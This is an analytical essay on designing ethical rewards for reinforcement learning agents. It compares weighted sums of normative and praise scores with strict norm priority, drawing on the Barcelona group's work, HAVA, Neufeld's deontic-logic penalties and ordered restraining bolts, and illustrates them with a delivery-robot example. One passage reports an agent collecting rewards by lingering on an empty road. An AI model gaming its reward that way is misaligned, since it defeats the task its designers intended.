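In a simpler case, a wall blocks the garden and the path, so the delivery robot can only pass by or phone for help. Phoning lowers its individual score from 10 to 8 and raises its evaluative score from 0 to 1, so phoning has the higher total if the evaluative score has a weight above 2.

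### Why a large enough weight exists

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this works for any finite model in which at least one policy is best on both scores. In such a model, there is a finite ethical weight for which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

The proof considers only policies that choose one definite act in each state. A finite model has finitely many of these, and at least one of them is always optimal. If such a policy is unethical, the sum of its normative and evaluative scores must be lower than that of an ethical policy in at least one state.

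The existence condition makes this step valid. An ethical policy has the highest V_N and the highest V_E, so no policy can have a higher sum, and any policy with the same sum must match both scores and therefore also be ethical. Without the condition, a policy with the highest sum could fall short of the maximum on one of the scores, and raising the weight would not correct that.

Because its sum is strictly lower, the unethical policy scores below the ethical one once the weight is large enough, and increasing the weight further widens the gap. There are finitely many policies, so there is a largest weight needed to beat an unethical policy. Any weight above it rules out all the unethical policies, so every optimal policy must be ethical. The ethical policies all have the same ethical scores, so the optimal ones are those with the highest individual score, which are the ethical-optimal policies.

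Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give a second proof in the 2022 paper. They compare an ethical-optimal policy with an unethical one that does better on the task, while gradually shifting the weight from the task to ethics. The unethical policy scores higher when only the task counts, and the ethical policy scores higher when only ethics counts, again because of the existence condition. The difference between their scores changes linearly with the weight, so it must cross zero somewhere in between, and the ethical policy scores higher from then on.

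Both proofs concern a particular set of rewards. If a designer doubled the individual rewards in the civility game, the weight would have to exceed 14 instead of 7. In their 2021 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite a warning by Peter Vamplew and others that the scale of the individual rewards strongly affects what an agent learns from a weighted sum. This is a good reason to calculate the weight rather than guess it.

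### The three-step algorithm

The calculation starts by finding the policies that are optimal for at least one ethical weight, a set known as the convex hull. To do this, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapt a 2008 algorithm by Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan. The original algorithm takes roughly n log n times as long as solving the problem with one reward, where n is the number of policies in the set. The adapted version saves time by considering only weightings in which the normative and evaluative rewards count equally. In the civility game, it finds the three policies in the table.

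The second step picks out the policy with the highest V_N + V_E, which is ethical-optimal under the existence condition.

The third step solves for the weight, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues show that it needs only one comparison, with the policy that has the second-highest ethical sum. As the weight rises, the lead passes to policies with higher and higher ethical sums, so the runner-up is the last to lose it. In the civility game the runner-up is the Regimented policy:

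0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w

The solution is w > 7, and the researchers chose 7.1. The agent then receives a single reward, R_0 + 7.1 × (R_N + R_E), and can learn from it with an ordinary algorithm.

The agent learned through Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each act in each state and is proven to find an optimal policy if it trains for long enough. The agent trained for 5,000 rounds and settled on the Ethical policy within 1,500. The 2022 paper gives a weight of 0.71 and an ethical score of 2.4 for this run. These figures match the workshop version of the game, in which the agent loses 10 points for a hit and gains 10 for using the bin, but not the 2022 paper's own rewards. Multiplying the ethical rewards by ten and dividing the weight by ten leaves the total reward unchanged, so the agent learns the same behaviour either way.

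Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say they expected this result, because the Ethical policy is optimal by the theorem and Q-learning finds optimal policies. The run is a useful check on the calculation and the code, but it adds little evidence for the definition of ethical behaviour, because they had already built that definition into the rewards.

### A survey agent that waits for the right moment

The group's second test is closer to a practical application. Rodríguez Soto reprints *An Ethical Conversational Agent to Respectfully Conduct In-Game Surveys* (2022), in which Eric Roselló-Marín, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues trained a chatbot to question people about a video game while they play it. Players forget details if the survey comes afterwards, but questions during play can spoil the game. The moral value is respect, which the researchers take to mean not disturbing an engaged player.

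The game is a three-level version of Pong, with menus before, between and after the levels. The chatbot has 12 questions and at each moment can either ask one or wait. A player can give a valid answer, skip the question for good, or reply that they don't know yet, in which case the chatbot can ask again later. During play, the player can also ignore the question. The chatbot treats a player who is moving the paddle as engaged.

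| Reward | When the chatbot receives it |
|---|---|
| Individual | +1 for a question that gets a valid answer |
| Normative | −2 for asking an engaged player, or for a question that gets a slow or non-valid answer; −2 for waiting when the player is not engaged |
| Evaluative | +1 for asking a player who is not engaged and getting a quick, valid answer |

Learning by trial and error takes too many games for human volunteers, so the researchers wrote a simulated player that responds according to fixed probabilities. They estimated from 500 games how the chatbot's acts change the situation, then ran the three-step algorithm on that estimate. The ethical weight had to exceed 0.49237, and they used 0.5. This is less than 2% above the threshold, which depends on estimated probabilities, so the guarantee is less secure here than in the civility game.

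Roselló-Marín and colleagues trained the chatbot for 1,000 games and compared it with one that learned from the individual reward alone. The ethical chatbot took longer to learn. By the end, it asked far fewer questions during play, asked most of its questions in the menus, and got valid answers more often.

The change in timing is the most important result because it is what the researchers meant by respect. The better answers depend heavily on how the simulated player behaves. During play, it ignores 10% of questions and skips 30% of the rest, so at most 63% can get a valid answer. In the menus after the first, it ignores none and skips only 5%. A chatbot that moves its questions to those menus will get better answers from this player, but a real player who wants to start the next level might be less patient.

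The first menu also causes a problem for the definition. The simulated player skips 60% of questions there and replies to the rest that it doesn't know the answer yet, so it never gives a valid answer. The chatbot therefore loses 2 points for asking, and it loses 2 points for waiting as well, because a player in a menu is not engaged. Every policy breaks a norm before the game begins, so none can have a normative score of zero or be ethical in the 2022 sense. The test has to rely on the 2021 definition, which requires only the best normative score available. The penalty for waiting is also hard to justify as a matter of respect, because the researchers included it to keep the chatbot from wasting quiet moments, a purpose closer to its task of collecting answers.

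As in the civility game, the chatbot never has to choose between following a norm and earning praise in any one decision. If the player is engaged, asking breaks a norm and cannot earn praise, so waiting is better. If the player is not engaged, waiting always breaks a norm, while asking may earn praise and at worst loses the same 2 points as waiting. The two scores could still favor different policies over a whole game. For example, asking during a lull in play might avoid a penalty for waiting but use up a question that would probably earn praise in the next menu. Roselló-Marín and colleagues work with the sum of the two scores, which would hide such a conflict, and they do not report checking whether any policy is best on both.

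Neither test can therefore show what an agent learns when the most praiseworthy policy breaks a norm. Placing the bin behind the other agent in the civility game would test this. The garbage could then reach the bin only by hitting that agent first, so the learning agent could not both follow the norm and earn the praise.

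## Adding the two scores together

A more lenient definition requires one maximum instead of two. A policy is ethical if and only if

V_N + V_E = the highest V_N + V_E that any policy has.

A finite model always has such a policy, so this definition gives an answer even when the two scores conflict. In the civility game with the bin behind the other agent, hitting that agent with the garbage and then getting it into the bin loses 1 point and later gains 1. Discounting makes the later point worth less, so the sum is below zero. Pushing the garbage aside gives a sum of 0, so that is the ethical policy.

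### When the two definitions agree

In their papers of 2021 and 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define an ethical policy by the two separate maxima but compute with the sum.

When the existence condition holds, this substitution is harmless because only a policy that is best on both scores can have the highest sum, as in the proof about the ethical weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used the same argument in 2022 to prove that every policy that is optimal for their ethical reward is ethical.

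The argument also gives designers a way to check for a conflict. Let M_N be the highest normative score that any policy has and M_E the highest evaluative score. Every policy then satisfies

V_N + V_E ≤ M_N + M_E

and the two sides are equal only for a policy that is best on both scores. Designers can compute M_N, M_E and the highest sum separately, each of which is an ordinary problem with a single reward. If the highest sum is lower than M_N + M_E, no policy is best on both scores. For the delivery robot, M_N + M_E is 0 + 3.5 = 3.5 and the highest sum is only 2. The group's published algorithm doesn't include this check. It treats the policy with the highest sum as ethical-optimal in any case, so a designer who runs it on the delivery robot gets an ethical weight and no warning.

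### When the ethical policy breaks a norm

The two definitions give different verdicts on the delivery robot.

| Policy | V_N | V_E | V_N + V_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CALL | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GATE | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| GARDEN | −1 | 3 | **2** |
| BLANKET | −2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

GARDEN has the highest sum, so it is the only ethical policy, even though the robot trespasses. Many people would agree. Stepping onto someone's lawn is a small wrong and clearing an injured person's airway is a great good, so a rule that never let that good outweigh that wrong would seem perverse.

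Adding the two scores also ranks every policy against every other, with ties where the sums are equal. On the icy pavement, where the robot has to slide through one garden or two, LEFT has a sum of 2 and RIGHT has a sum of 1. Both are unethical under the 2022 definition.

Adding the two scores also has a practical advantage. It gives the same result as adding the two rewards after each act and then taking the total, so an agent can learn from the single reward R_N + R_E. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that all the existing proofs for learning with one reward then apply. Most other ways of combining scores lack this property. If a designer squares the total penalty, for example, the amount each breach adds depends on how many came before it, so the agent would have to keep count of its breaches.

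The same arithmetic also has less attractive results. BLANKET ranks above CALL, so a robot that trespasses and takes someone's property counts as better than one that phones from the pavement. Serious wrongs lower the score no more than small ones, because under the 2022 rules every broken norm subtracts one point. Suppose the garden is open to the public, but the robot can reach the injured person only by knocking down a bystander in the gateway. If one norm prohibits this, the robot's scores are again −1 and 3, so knocking the bystander down counts as the ethical policy.

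### More weight on ethics leads to trespass

So far the calculation has left out the robot's own task. With the individual score included, the robot maximises V_0 + w·(V_N + V_E), where w is the ethical weight:

| Policy | Total |
|---|---|
| PASS | 10 |
| CALL | 8 + w |
| GATE | 6 + 1.1w |
| GARDEN | 5 + 2w |
| BLANKET | 4 + 1.5w |

PASS is best when the weight w is below 2, and CALL is best when w is between 2 and 3. GARDEN is best for every w above 3, because its score, 5 + 2w, is then greater than CALL's, 8 + w.

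A designer who worries about ethics will be inclined to raise the weight, but in this case raising it past 3 makes a robot that broke no norms start trespassing. The three-step algorithm has the same result, because it selects GARDEN as the policy with the highest ethical sum and CALL as the runner-up, then returns a weight just above 3.

At lower weights, the robot stays out of the garden because going in would lose it 3 points on its own task. The norm alone would not keep it out, since GARDEN has a higher ethical sum than CALL at every weight. If giving first aid took no longer than phoning, GARDEN would have an individual score of 8, and the robot would switch from passing by to trespassing at a weight of 1 without ever preferring to phone.

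### The unit of praise

The sum treats one broken norm as equal to one act with an evaluation of 1. To see how much depends on this, multiply the evaluative score by a number k before adding it:

V_N + k·V_E

When the existence condition holds, k makes no difference, because a policy that is best on both scores has the highest total for every positive k. For the delivery robot, however, k determines which policy has the highest total.

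| Value of k | Ethical policy | Why the verdict changes at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | CALL | GARDEN's −1 + 3k overtakes CALL's k |
| 0.5 to 2 | GARDEN | BLANKET's −2 + 3.5k overtakes GARDEN's −1 + 3k |
| Above 2 | BLANKET | No later change |

The Barcelona group's experiments use several ratios of reward to penalty. In the civility game, the reward for using the bin equals the penalty for hitting the other agent. In the gathering game, a donation earns 0.7, against a penalty of 1. The survey chatbot earns 1 for a well-timed question, against a penalty of 2. If the delivery robot's designer used the chatbot's ratio, k would be 0.5, and CALL and GARDEN would tie.

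A designer could choose a low k to keep the robot out of gardens, but that value is only reliable for the cases it was chosen for. With k at 0.4, one injured person isn't enough to justify a trespass. If three people in the garden each need the same first aid, the evaluative score of going in rises to 7. The total is then −1 + 0.4 × 7 = 1.8, compared with 0.4 for phoning, so the robot would go in. The designer may want that for trespass, but for a norm that should hold whatever is at stake, they would have to lower k each time the stakes rose.

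The verdict also depends on how the designer divides behaviour into acts. The table of acts lists clearing the airway and watching the person's breathing separately, each with an evaluation of 1. A designer could just as reasonably have listed "give first aid" as one act. GARDEN would then have an evaluative score of 2 and a sum of 1, and GATE would be ethical with a sum of 1.1. Time matters too, because an agent receives a reward for each act. If watching someone's breathing counts as a new act every minute, trespassing becomes more ethical the longer the ambulance takes, although the robot enters the garden only once.

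Researchers who train language models on several rewards have the same difficulty with units. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that most studies reduce the rewards to a single number. GDPO, one of the methods it lists, normalises each reward's "advantage" (how much better a response does than expected) before adding the advantages together, so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are larger.

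Normalising removes the arbitrary unit, but it can make the choice between two policies depend on a third that the robot wouldn't choose anyway. One simple way to normalise is to divide each of the robot's scores by its range across the five policies, which is 2 for the normative score and 3.5 for the evaluative score. GARDEN then wins with a total of 0.36, and CALL has 0.29. If there is no blanket on the porch, BLANKET is no longer an option and the ranges shrink to 1 and 3. CALL then rises to 0.33 and GARDEN falls to 0, so the robot should no longer enter the garden.

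### Keeping the rewards separate, then adding them

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues split the ethical reward in two to keep an agent from accumulating praise at the expense of norms. The strict definition prevents this because no amount of praise makes up for a normative score below the maximum.

But the agent learns from a single number, R_0 + w·(R_N + R_E), rather than from the strict definition. A single ethical reward with the same totals would produce the same behaviour. An agent that loses 1 point and gains 3 ends up with as much as one that breaks no norm and gains 2. GARDEN is optimal above a weight of 3 because the robot accepts one penalty in return for two extra points of praise. Splitting the reward doesn't prevent this trade, but it lets the designer inspect the two scores and discover the trade afterwards.

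Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add the two rewards without further weighting because they consider the two dimensions equally important. In support, they cite Roderick Chisholm, William Frankena, Amitai and Oren Etzioni, and a textbook by van de Poel and Royakkers. Earlier in the paper, they cite Chisholm, Frankena and the Etzionis for the weaker claim that judging an act fully requires both dimensions. That claim doesn't imply that the two are equally important. A doctor needs to know both a patient's temperature and blood pressure, but a good reading on one doesn't cancel a bad reading on the other.

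Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also adopt David Heyd's distinction between minimum conditions and ideals, which gives the two dimensions unequal roles. On a natural reading, doing more than the minimum in one respect doesn't excuse falling below it in another. For example, a shopkeeper who gives generously to charity still has to pay his suppliers. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe norms as the minimum that an agent should respect to live alongside people, which is hard to reconcile with letting one point of praise offset one breach.

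They also want their account of moral values to be compatible with virtue ethics, consequentialism and duty ethics. Duty ethics, as they describe it, includes norms that hold under any circumstances, such as the norm against killing. Adding the two scores together allows no such norms, because each penalty is finite and enough praise outweighs it. The strict definition avoids this problem, but only by leaving conflicts without an ethical policy.

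I think the claim of equal importance went unexamined because none of the group's theorems depend on it. Under the existence condition, any positive value of k would have worked.

### A policy that no weighted sum selects

None of the other four policies dominates GATE, because PASS and CALL have lower evaluative scores and GARDEN and BLANKET have lower normative scores. Yet with the scores in the table, no choice of positive weights gives GATE the highest weighted total.

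CALL and GARDEN have an average normative score of −0.5, the same as GATE's, and an average evaluative score of 2, while GATE's is 1.6. So whatever the weights, GATE's total is below the average of the other two totals. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so at least one of them must have a higher total than GATE. Including the task doesn't change this, because CALL and GARDEN have an average individual score of 6.5 and GATE has 6.

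On a graph of the two moral scores, GATE lies below the straight line from CALL to GARDEN. To come first for some weights, it would have to lie above the line, with an evaluative score of more than 2. GATE is therefore outside the convex hull, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a weighted sum can never find such policies, but replied that their own method doesn't have this limit. An ethical policy in their sense has the highest ethical sum, so it comes first when all the weight is on ethics, which puts it on the convex hull. The reply is correct where the existence condition holds, but it doesn't help a designer who wants GATE.

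A designer might well want GATE. Perhaps the neighbours would accept an even chance of trespass in an emergency but nothing more. GATE would then be the most praiseworthy policy they would accept, but the designer could not get the robot to learn it by adjusting weights.

Adjusting the weights during training doesn't help either, since some other policy scores higher than GATE at every setting. This matters because many methods that look different also use a weighted sum. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method that maximises one objective while setting limits on the others can amount to a weighted sum whose weights change as the agent trains.

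The same paper reports a proof that weights can recover every undominated stationary policy. Stationary policies choose based only on the present state, and their range of possible scores is convex. This seems to contradict the case of GATE, but the proof relies on policies that may choose at random. A robot that tossed a coin between CALL and GARDEN would have average scores of −0.5 and 2, and GATE would then be dominated. The delivery robot can't toss coins, so GATE remains undominated and no weights can recover it.

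### The objection to a single number

The best-known criticism of weighted sums in this field is older than the Barcelona group's definitions. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) considered the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks proposed for constraining AI systems. All of these frameworks require decisions to take account of several factors that may conflict. Vamplew and colleagues argued that the usual approach in AI, which is to maximize the expected value of a single numerical utility, gives too little support for such decisions. They proposed keeping a separate utility for each factor and choosing among acts by a rule that need not be a weighted sum.

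The argument became part of a larger dispute in 2021, when David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) confirms that their hypothesis concerns a single reward. It replies that weighing conflicting objectives is a critical part of both natural and artificial intelligence, and that maximising one number may not produce this ability. It also considers whether an agent that receives only one reward could work out separate objectives. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same case in the context of AI alignment and claims that separate rewards may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from one.

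"Impossible" is right for GATE, as long as the robot can't choose at random, but too strong for CALL, which a designer can get with any k below 0.5. The more serious difficulty with CALL is that the designer has to know in advance which k will keep the robot on the pavement, and find a new one when the facts change.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that a weighted sum cannot preserve an absolute priority, because it assumes that a gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another. The paper recommends ranking the objectives or setting firm limits on them in cases with such priorities. In other cases, a designer may want gains to offset losses, and the trespass is arguably one of these. The objection is therefore strongest against using a sum for every norm, including the norm against knocking people down.

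Language models are now the main place where designers face this choice. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard training often encodes people's preferences as a single reward or a yes-or-no label, which hides trade-offs that vary with the context. It describes SteerLM and HelpSteer as alternatives that use an explicit signal to control which quality the model emphasises, such as helpfulness or safety. A delivery robot built this way would have an adjustable k, so whoever set k, rather than the robot's makers, would have to decide how much praise a breach is worth.

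### Weighing rewards by reputation

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) brings norms into the reward by multiplication rather than a weighted sum. It multiplies the task reward by the agent's "reputation", a number between 0 and 1. Legal and safety norms are mandatory, and if the agent chooses an act that breaks one, the system carries out the closest permitted act instead. Social norms, which the system learns from data about how people behave, are tentative. The agent can break them, but doing so lowers its reputation.

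If the reputation is w and the task reward is r, the agent receives

w·r when r is zero or more, and

(2 − w)·r when r is negative.

With a reputation of 1, the agent gets its ordinary reward. With a reputation of 0, it gets no reward for its successes and double the penalty for its failures. After each act that complies with the norms, the reputation rises by α·(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, up to a maximum of 1. The increase is small when w is near 0, so an agent with a low reputation recovers slowly at first. The designer chooses α, which controls how quickly the reputation recovers.

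Varys and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 49 cells, nine of them lawn. The agent gets 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Under a social norm, the agent should keep off the lawn, and its reputation falls to 0 if it doesn't. The red and yellow routes cross the lawn, and the green one goes around it.

| α | Steps to recover full reputation | Red | Yellow | Green |
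|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | **86** | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | **75** | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | **73** | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | **67** |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | **67** |

As in a weighted sum, the best policy depends on a number that the designer picks, but HAVA improves on a weighted sum in two ways. First, doubling all the task rewards doubles every total and leaves the order of the routes unchanged, whereas in a weighted sum the designer would have to double the ethical weight too to keep the same order. Second, making HAVA stricter never favours a breach. The green route keeps its 67 points however low α goes, so a designer can lower α until the green route wins. The delivery robot lacked this safeguard because its ethical reward included praise that it could earn only by trespassing, but HAVA has no reward for praise.

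Oddly, the loss at the goal depends on how many steps the agent has left after its last offence, and hardly at all on the number of offences, because any step on the lawn sets the reputation to 0. An agent that crosses several lawn tiles early and then behaves well can collect the full 100 points, but one that crosses a single tile just before the goal gets almost nothing.

In a second test, a car in a traffic simulator had to cross a junction and give way to a vehicle with priority. The speed limit and the junction rules were mandatory. The social norms concerned how sharply drivers speed up and slow down, and the system learned them from simulated human drivers. Those drivers cleared the junction in 217 to 225 time steps.

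| Agent | Average time steps to clear the junction | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory norms only | About 150 | Accelerates abruptly to avoid waiting |
| Learned norms only | About 160 | Crosses without giving way |
| HAVA, α = 0.5 | About 200 | Breaks social norms more often |
| HAVA, α = 0.1 | About 225 | Waits as the human drivers do |

The two agents with only one group of norms show why Varys and colleagues wanted both. The car with only mandatory norms drove legally but aggressively, and the car with only learned norms could not distinguish safety rules from habits. With α at 0.1, a statistical test found no significant difference between HAVA's driving and human driving (p = 0.42), but it found clear differences between human driving and that of the other two agents.

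That result is weaker evidence of good conduct than it may appear. The researchers tried higher values of α first and chose the one that produced human-like driving, so they were partly searching for that match. Where the two groups of norms allow some of the same acts, they also define alignment as passing this test. An agent can pass a test for differences because there is too little data to find any. The standard is also only as good as the drivers it is based on. Varys and colleagues concede that HAVA cannot distinguish antisocial from social behaviour if both are legal and appear in the data.

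With HAVA, the delivery robot's designers would decide which norms are mandatory instead of how much praise a trespass is worth. If the norm against trespass is mandatory, the robot stays out of the garden even if someone is lying there. It then has no reason to phone unless the learned norms include phoning, because PASS has the higher task reward. If they do, rolling past would ruin the robot's reputation, but if the customer lived far enough away, the robot could recover its reputation before the delivery and still collect all 10 points.

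## Putting norms before praise

When normative and evaluative scores are added together, enough praise can make up for any broken norm. A designer who finds this unacceptable can give norms priority and use praise only to choose among policies whose normative scores are good enough. "Good enough" may mean the best score available or a score within some limit. The strictest version leaves praise out altogether.

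### Counting only the norms

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, adapted the Barcelona group's 2021 definition by dropping its evaluative half. A policy is ethical if and only if

V_N = the highest V_N that any policy has.

The ethical policy with the highest individual score is again ethical-optimal. A finite model always has a policy with the highest normative score, so this definition needs no existence condition.

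For the delivery robot, PASS and CALL both have a normative score of 0, so under this definition both are ethical and the other three policies are not. The robot then chooses between them by individual score, which is 10 for PASS and 8 for CALL, so it rolls past the injured person. Whether a robot that does nothing in such a case deserves to be called ethical is a separate dispute. A designer who wants the robot to phone for help has to make phoning a duty, which would give PASS a normative score of −1 and leave CALL as the only ethical policy.

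### Penalties from a logic of norms

Neufeld's main concern was how to decide which acts deserve a penalty. This is easy for "do not exceed 50 kph" but harder when norms interact. For example, a driver may not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. To apply this exception, a machine also needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, and some account of what counts as safe. Such "counts as" rules are constitutive norms, while rules that oblige, forbid or permit something are regulative norms.

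Neufeld wrote both in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligation, prohibition and permission, and "defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. Each time the agent acts during training, a program turns the current state into a list of facts and combines it with the norms. It also adds a constraint that the agent can do only one thing at a time, so an obligation to do one act rules out the others. If a theorem prover can then prove that the chosen act is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty. Otherwise it receives 0.

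The size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical, because rescaling it leaves their normative scores in the same order. An act also gets the same penalty no matter how many norms it breaks, whereas the Barcelona group's 2022 rules subtract a point for each norm broken.

The logic is most useful for exceptions. Neufeld gives the example of a parent driving a dying child to hospital. One norm forbids speeding but a stronger one requires it here, so the theorem prover doesn't conclude that speeding is forbidden, and the parent receives no penalty. The delivery robot's designer could write a similar exception that permits entering private land when someone's life is in danger. GARDEN would then have a normative score of 0.

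Neufeld points out two weaknesses in the method. First, it gives no penalty for following the stronger norm, even if the agent caused the conflict itself, as the robot did when it promised two deliveries for the same hour. A designer might want some penalty in that case whatever the agent does next. Second, the method works poorly for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after the agent has broken another norm. Suppose a robot must keep off a lawn and must apologise if it doesn't. The original obligation makes every other act forbidden, so the robot gets the same penalty whether or not it apologises.

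### Pac-Man and the blue ghost

Neufeld tested the method on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves around a five-by-three grid and tries to eat 11 food pellets while a ghost wanders at random. Winning adds 500 points to the score, losing to the ghost subtracts 500, and each step subtracts 1. If Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghost turns blue for a while, and Pac-Man can eat it for another 200 points.

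The agent, Pac-Man, had a duty to be benevolent at all times. Two constitutive norms defined what would violate this duty: eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The theorem prover had to derive from the duty and these norms that Pac-Man may not eat a blue ghost.

One agent learned from game points alone, and a second learned from a weighted sum of game points and penalties. A third used thresholded lexicographic learning, which first finds the acts with the best expected normative total in each state, treating all totals above a threshold as equal, and then picks the one with the most expected game points. Neufeld set the threshold at 0, the highest total possible, so game points only decided between acts that tied for the best normative total.

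Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. Neufeld also tested the agents with a supervisor, a separate module that removes forbidden acts from an agent's options during play.

| Learning method | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game points only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Weighted sum | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
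| Norms strictly first | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Game points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |
| Norms strictly first | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The weighted sum and the strict priority led to the same policy. The Barcelona group's theorem predicts this for large enough weights when there is only one ethical score.

However, the policy both methods learned was probably not ethical by Neufeld's own definition. With the supervisor, the same agents ate almost no ghosts, so policies with far fewer violations existed. The methods' agreement is therefore better evidence that they have the same target than that they reached it.

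In a further test, Neufeld gave Pac-Man explicit permission to eat blue ghosts. Both agents went back to eating 0.851 per game, the same number as the agent without norms, so the exception worked as intended.

### Praise as a tie-breaker

The Pac-Man agents could not earn praise, so their second criterion, after the norms, was the game score. A designer can add praise by ranking it below the norms and above the task. A policy is then ethical if and only if it has the highest V_N of any policy and the highest V_E among the policies with that V_N. This order is called lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where words are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters are the same.

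PASS and CALL tie on norms, and CALL earns more praise, so the delivery robot phones from the pavement. When some policy is best on both scores, this definition selects the same policies as the strict one. It also selects a policy when the strict one selects none. If the owner lets the robot into the garden but not onto the porch to take the blanket, GARDEN is ethical, because it earns the most praise without breaking a norm.

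The order also removes the need to decide how much praise would outweigh a norm violation. Multiplying all the praise by ten, or counting first aid as five acts instead of two, can't lift GARDEN above CALL, because CALL already has the better normative score. The robot also may not knock down a bystander to reach someone who needs help, however many people are waiting.

In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) similarly argues for putting norms before an agent's task. If violations only subtract a penalty from the reward, and the reward has no upper limit, the agent may find a reward large enough to justify a violation. Alcaraz also considers cancelling the reward whenever the agent breaks a norm, but then an agent about to lose points would benefit from a violation, and a second violation would bring no further penalty. Alcaraz's agent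 instead estimates future reward and future violations separately, and uses the reward only to choose among the acts with the fewest expected violations.

The argument about unlimited rewards also applies to praise, since a robot can always meet a larger group of injured people. It is persuasive for norms that should hold whatever the stakes, but it is much weaker for the norm against trespassing. If the robot's only options were to step on the lawn or let the person suffocate, giving norms strict priority would keep it on the pavement. The designer can avoid this by writing an exception for emergencies into the norm, so that the robot enters the garden and still leaves the blanket alone. But this works only for exceptions the designer anticipated.

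### Ranking norms against each other

So far every broken norm has counted the same, so a robot that can't avoid sliding into either a hedge or a pedestrian treats the two as equally bad. Ranking the norms themselves solves this.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) laid the groundwork in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* by adapting the restraining bolt, a technique that rewards an agent for satisfying a rule. As AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains, a rule such as "if there are pedestrians at the crossing, stop" is also satisfied when there are no pedestrians. An agent can then collect rewards by lingering on an empty road. The normative version penalises violations instead.

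Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan then added the ranking in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. Their ordered normative restraining bolts describe each norm by the sequence of events that would violate it. For "reach the market before sunset", this is leaving home and not reaching the market by sunset. A small state machine for each norm tracks the events, signals a violation when the sequence is complete, and resets to detect the next one. The agent's state includes the current state of every machine, so the agent can learn norms about deadlines even though the standard model uses only the present state.

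The designer ranks the norms, and the agent aims for a policy that minimises violations of the first norm, then, among the policies that do so, violations of the second, and so on. Later violations count for less. Such a policy always exists, even when the norms conflict, because each step chooses only among the policies left by the previous one. To make it learnable, Neufeld and colleagues extend the Barcelona group's method and compute the smallest weights that put the target policy ahead of the rest. They prove that any policy optimal for these weights respects the ranking.

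A strict order and a weighted sum are therefore compatible in a finite model, if someone calculates the weights for that model.

The tests use a game about a travelling merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The first norm requires the merchant to reach the market before sunset, and a lower-ranked one forbids entering areas where bandits attack. The only way to the market goes through one such area. With only the norm against danger, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms ranked, the merchant crossed that area, then avoided a second dangerous one even though the route through it had more resources.

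The computed weights were 15.5 for the deadline and 57.5 for avoiding danger, even though avoiding danger ranked lower. A norm's weight depends on both its rank and how much the agent stands to gain by breaking it, so one cannot infer the ranking from the weights.

In another test, the merchant had to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it in a dangerous area. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, the kind of rule that caused problems for the earlier method. The merchant handed over its goods in the one dangerous area it had to cross and avoided the next. A third test banned cutting wood, but after 15 steps it allowed a merchant with no wood to cut some. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and then cut no more.

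These guarantees take a lot of computation. Even with a small grid and two norms, finding the two weights for the first test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The tests cover conflicts among norms, or between norms and the merchant's business. A designer could add praise as another objective below the norms, but Neufeld and colleagues didn't test this.

### A one per cent risk

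Strict priority has a serious problem with risk. Suppose the delivery robot has to roll to the edge of the pavement to get a phone signal, and one time in a hundred a wheel crosses the property line. CALL now has a normative score of −0.01 and an evaluative score of 1, while PASS still has 0 on both. PASS is therefore the only policy with the best normative score, so the robot must leave the injured person without help.

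Reducing the risk to one in a million or raising the praise for phoning to a thousand points makes no difference, because praise only counts when the options carry exactly the same risk. Most useful acts carry some risk of breaking a norm, so a definition meant to put praise second would in practice almost ignore it.

Learning makes exact ties even rarer. Alcaraz notes that an agent's estimates may not have settled completely, so two equally good acts might score 0.999 and 0.998, and a strict order would discard the second. The delivery robot could then pass by because of a small estimation error.

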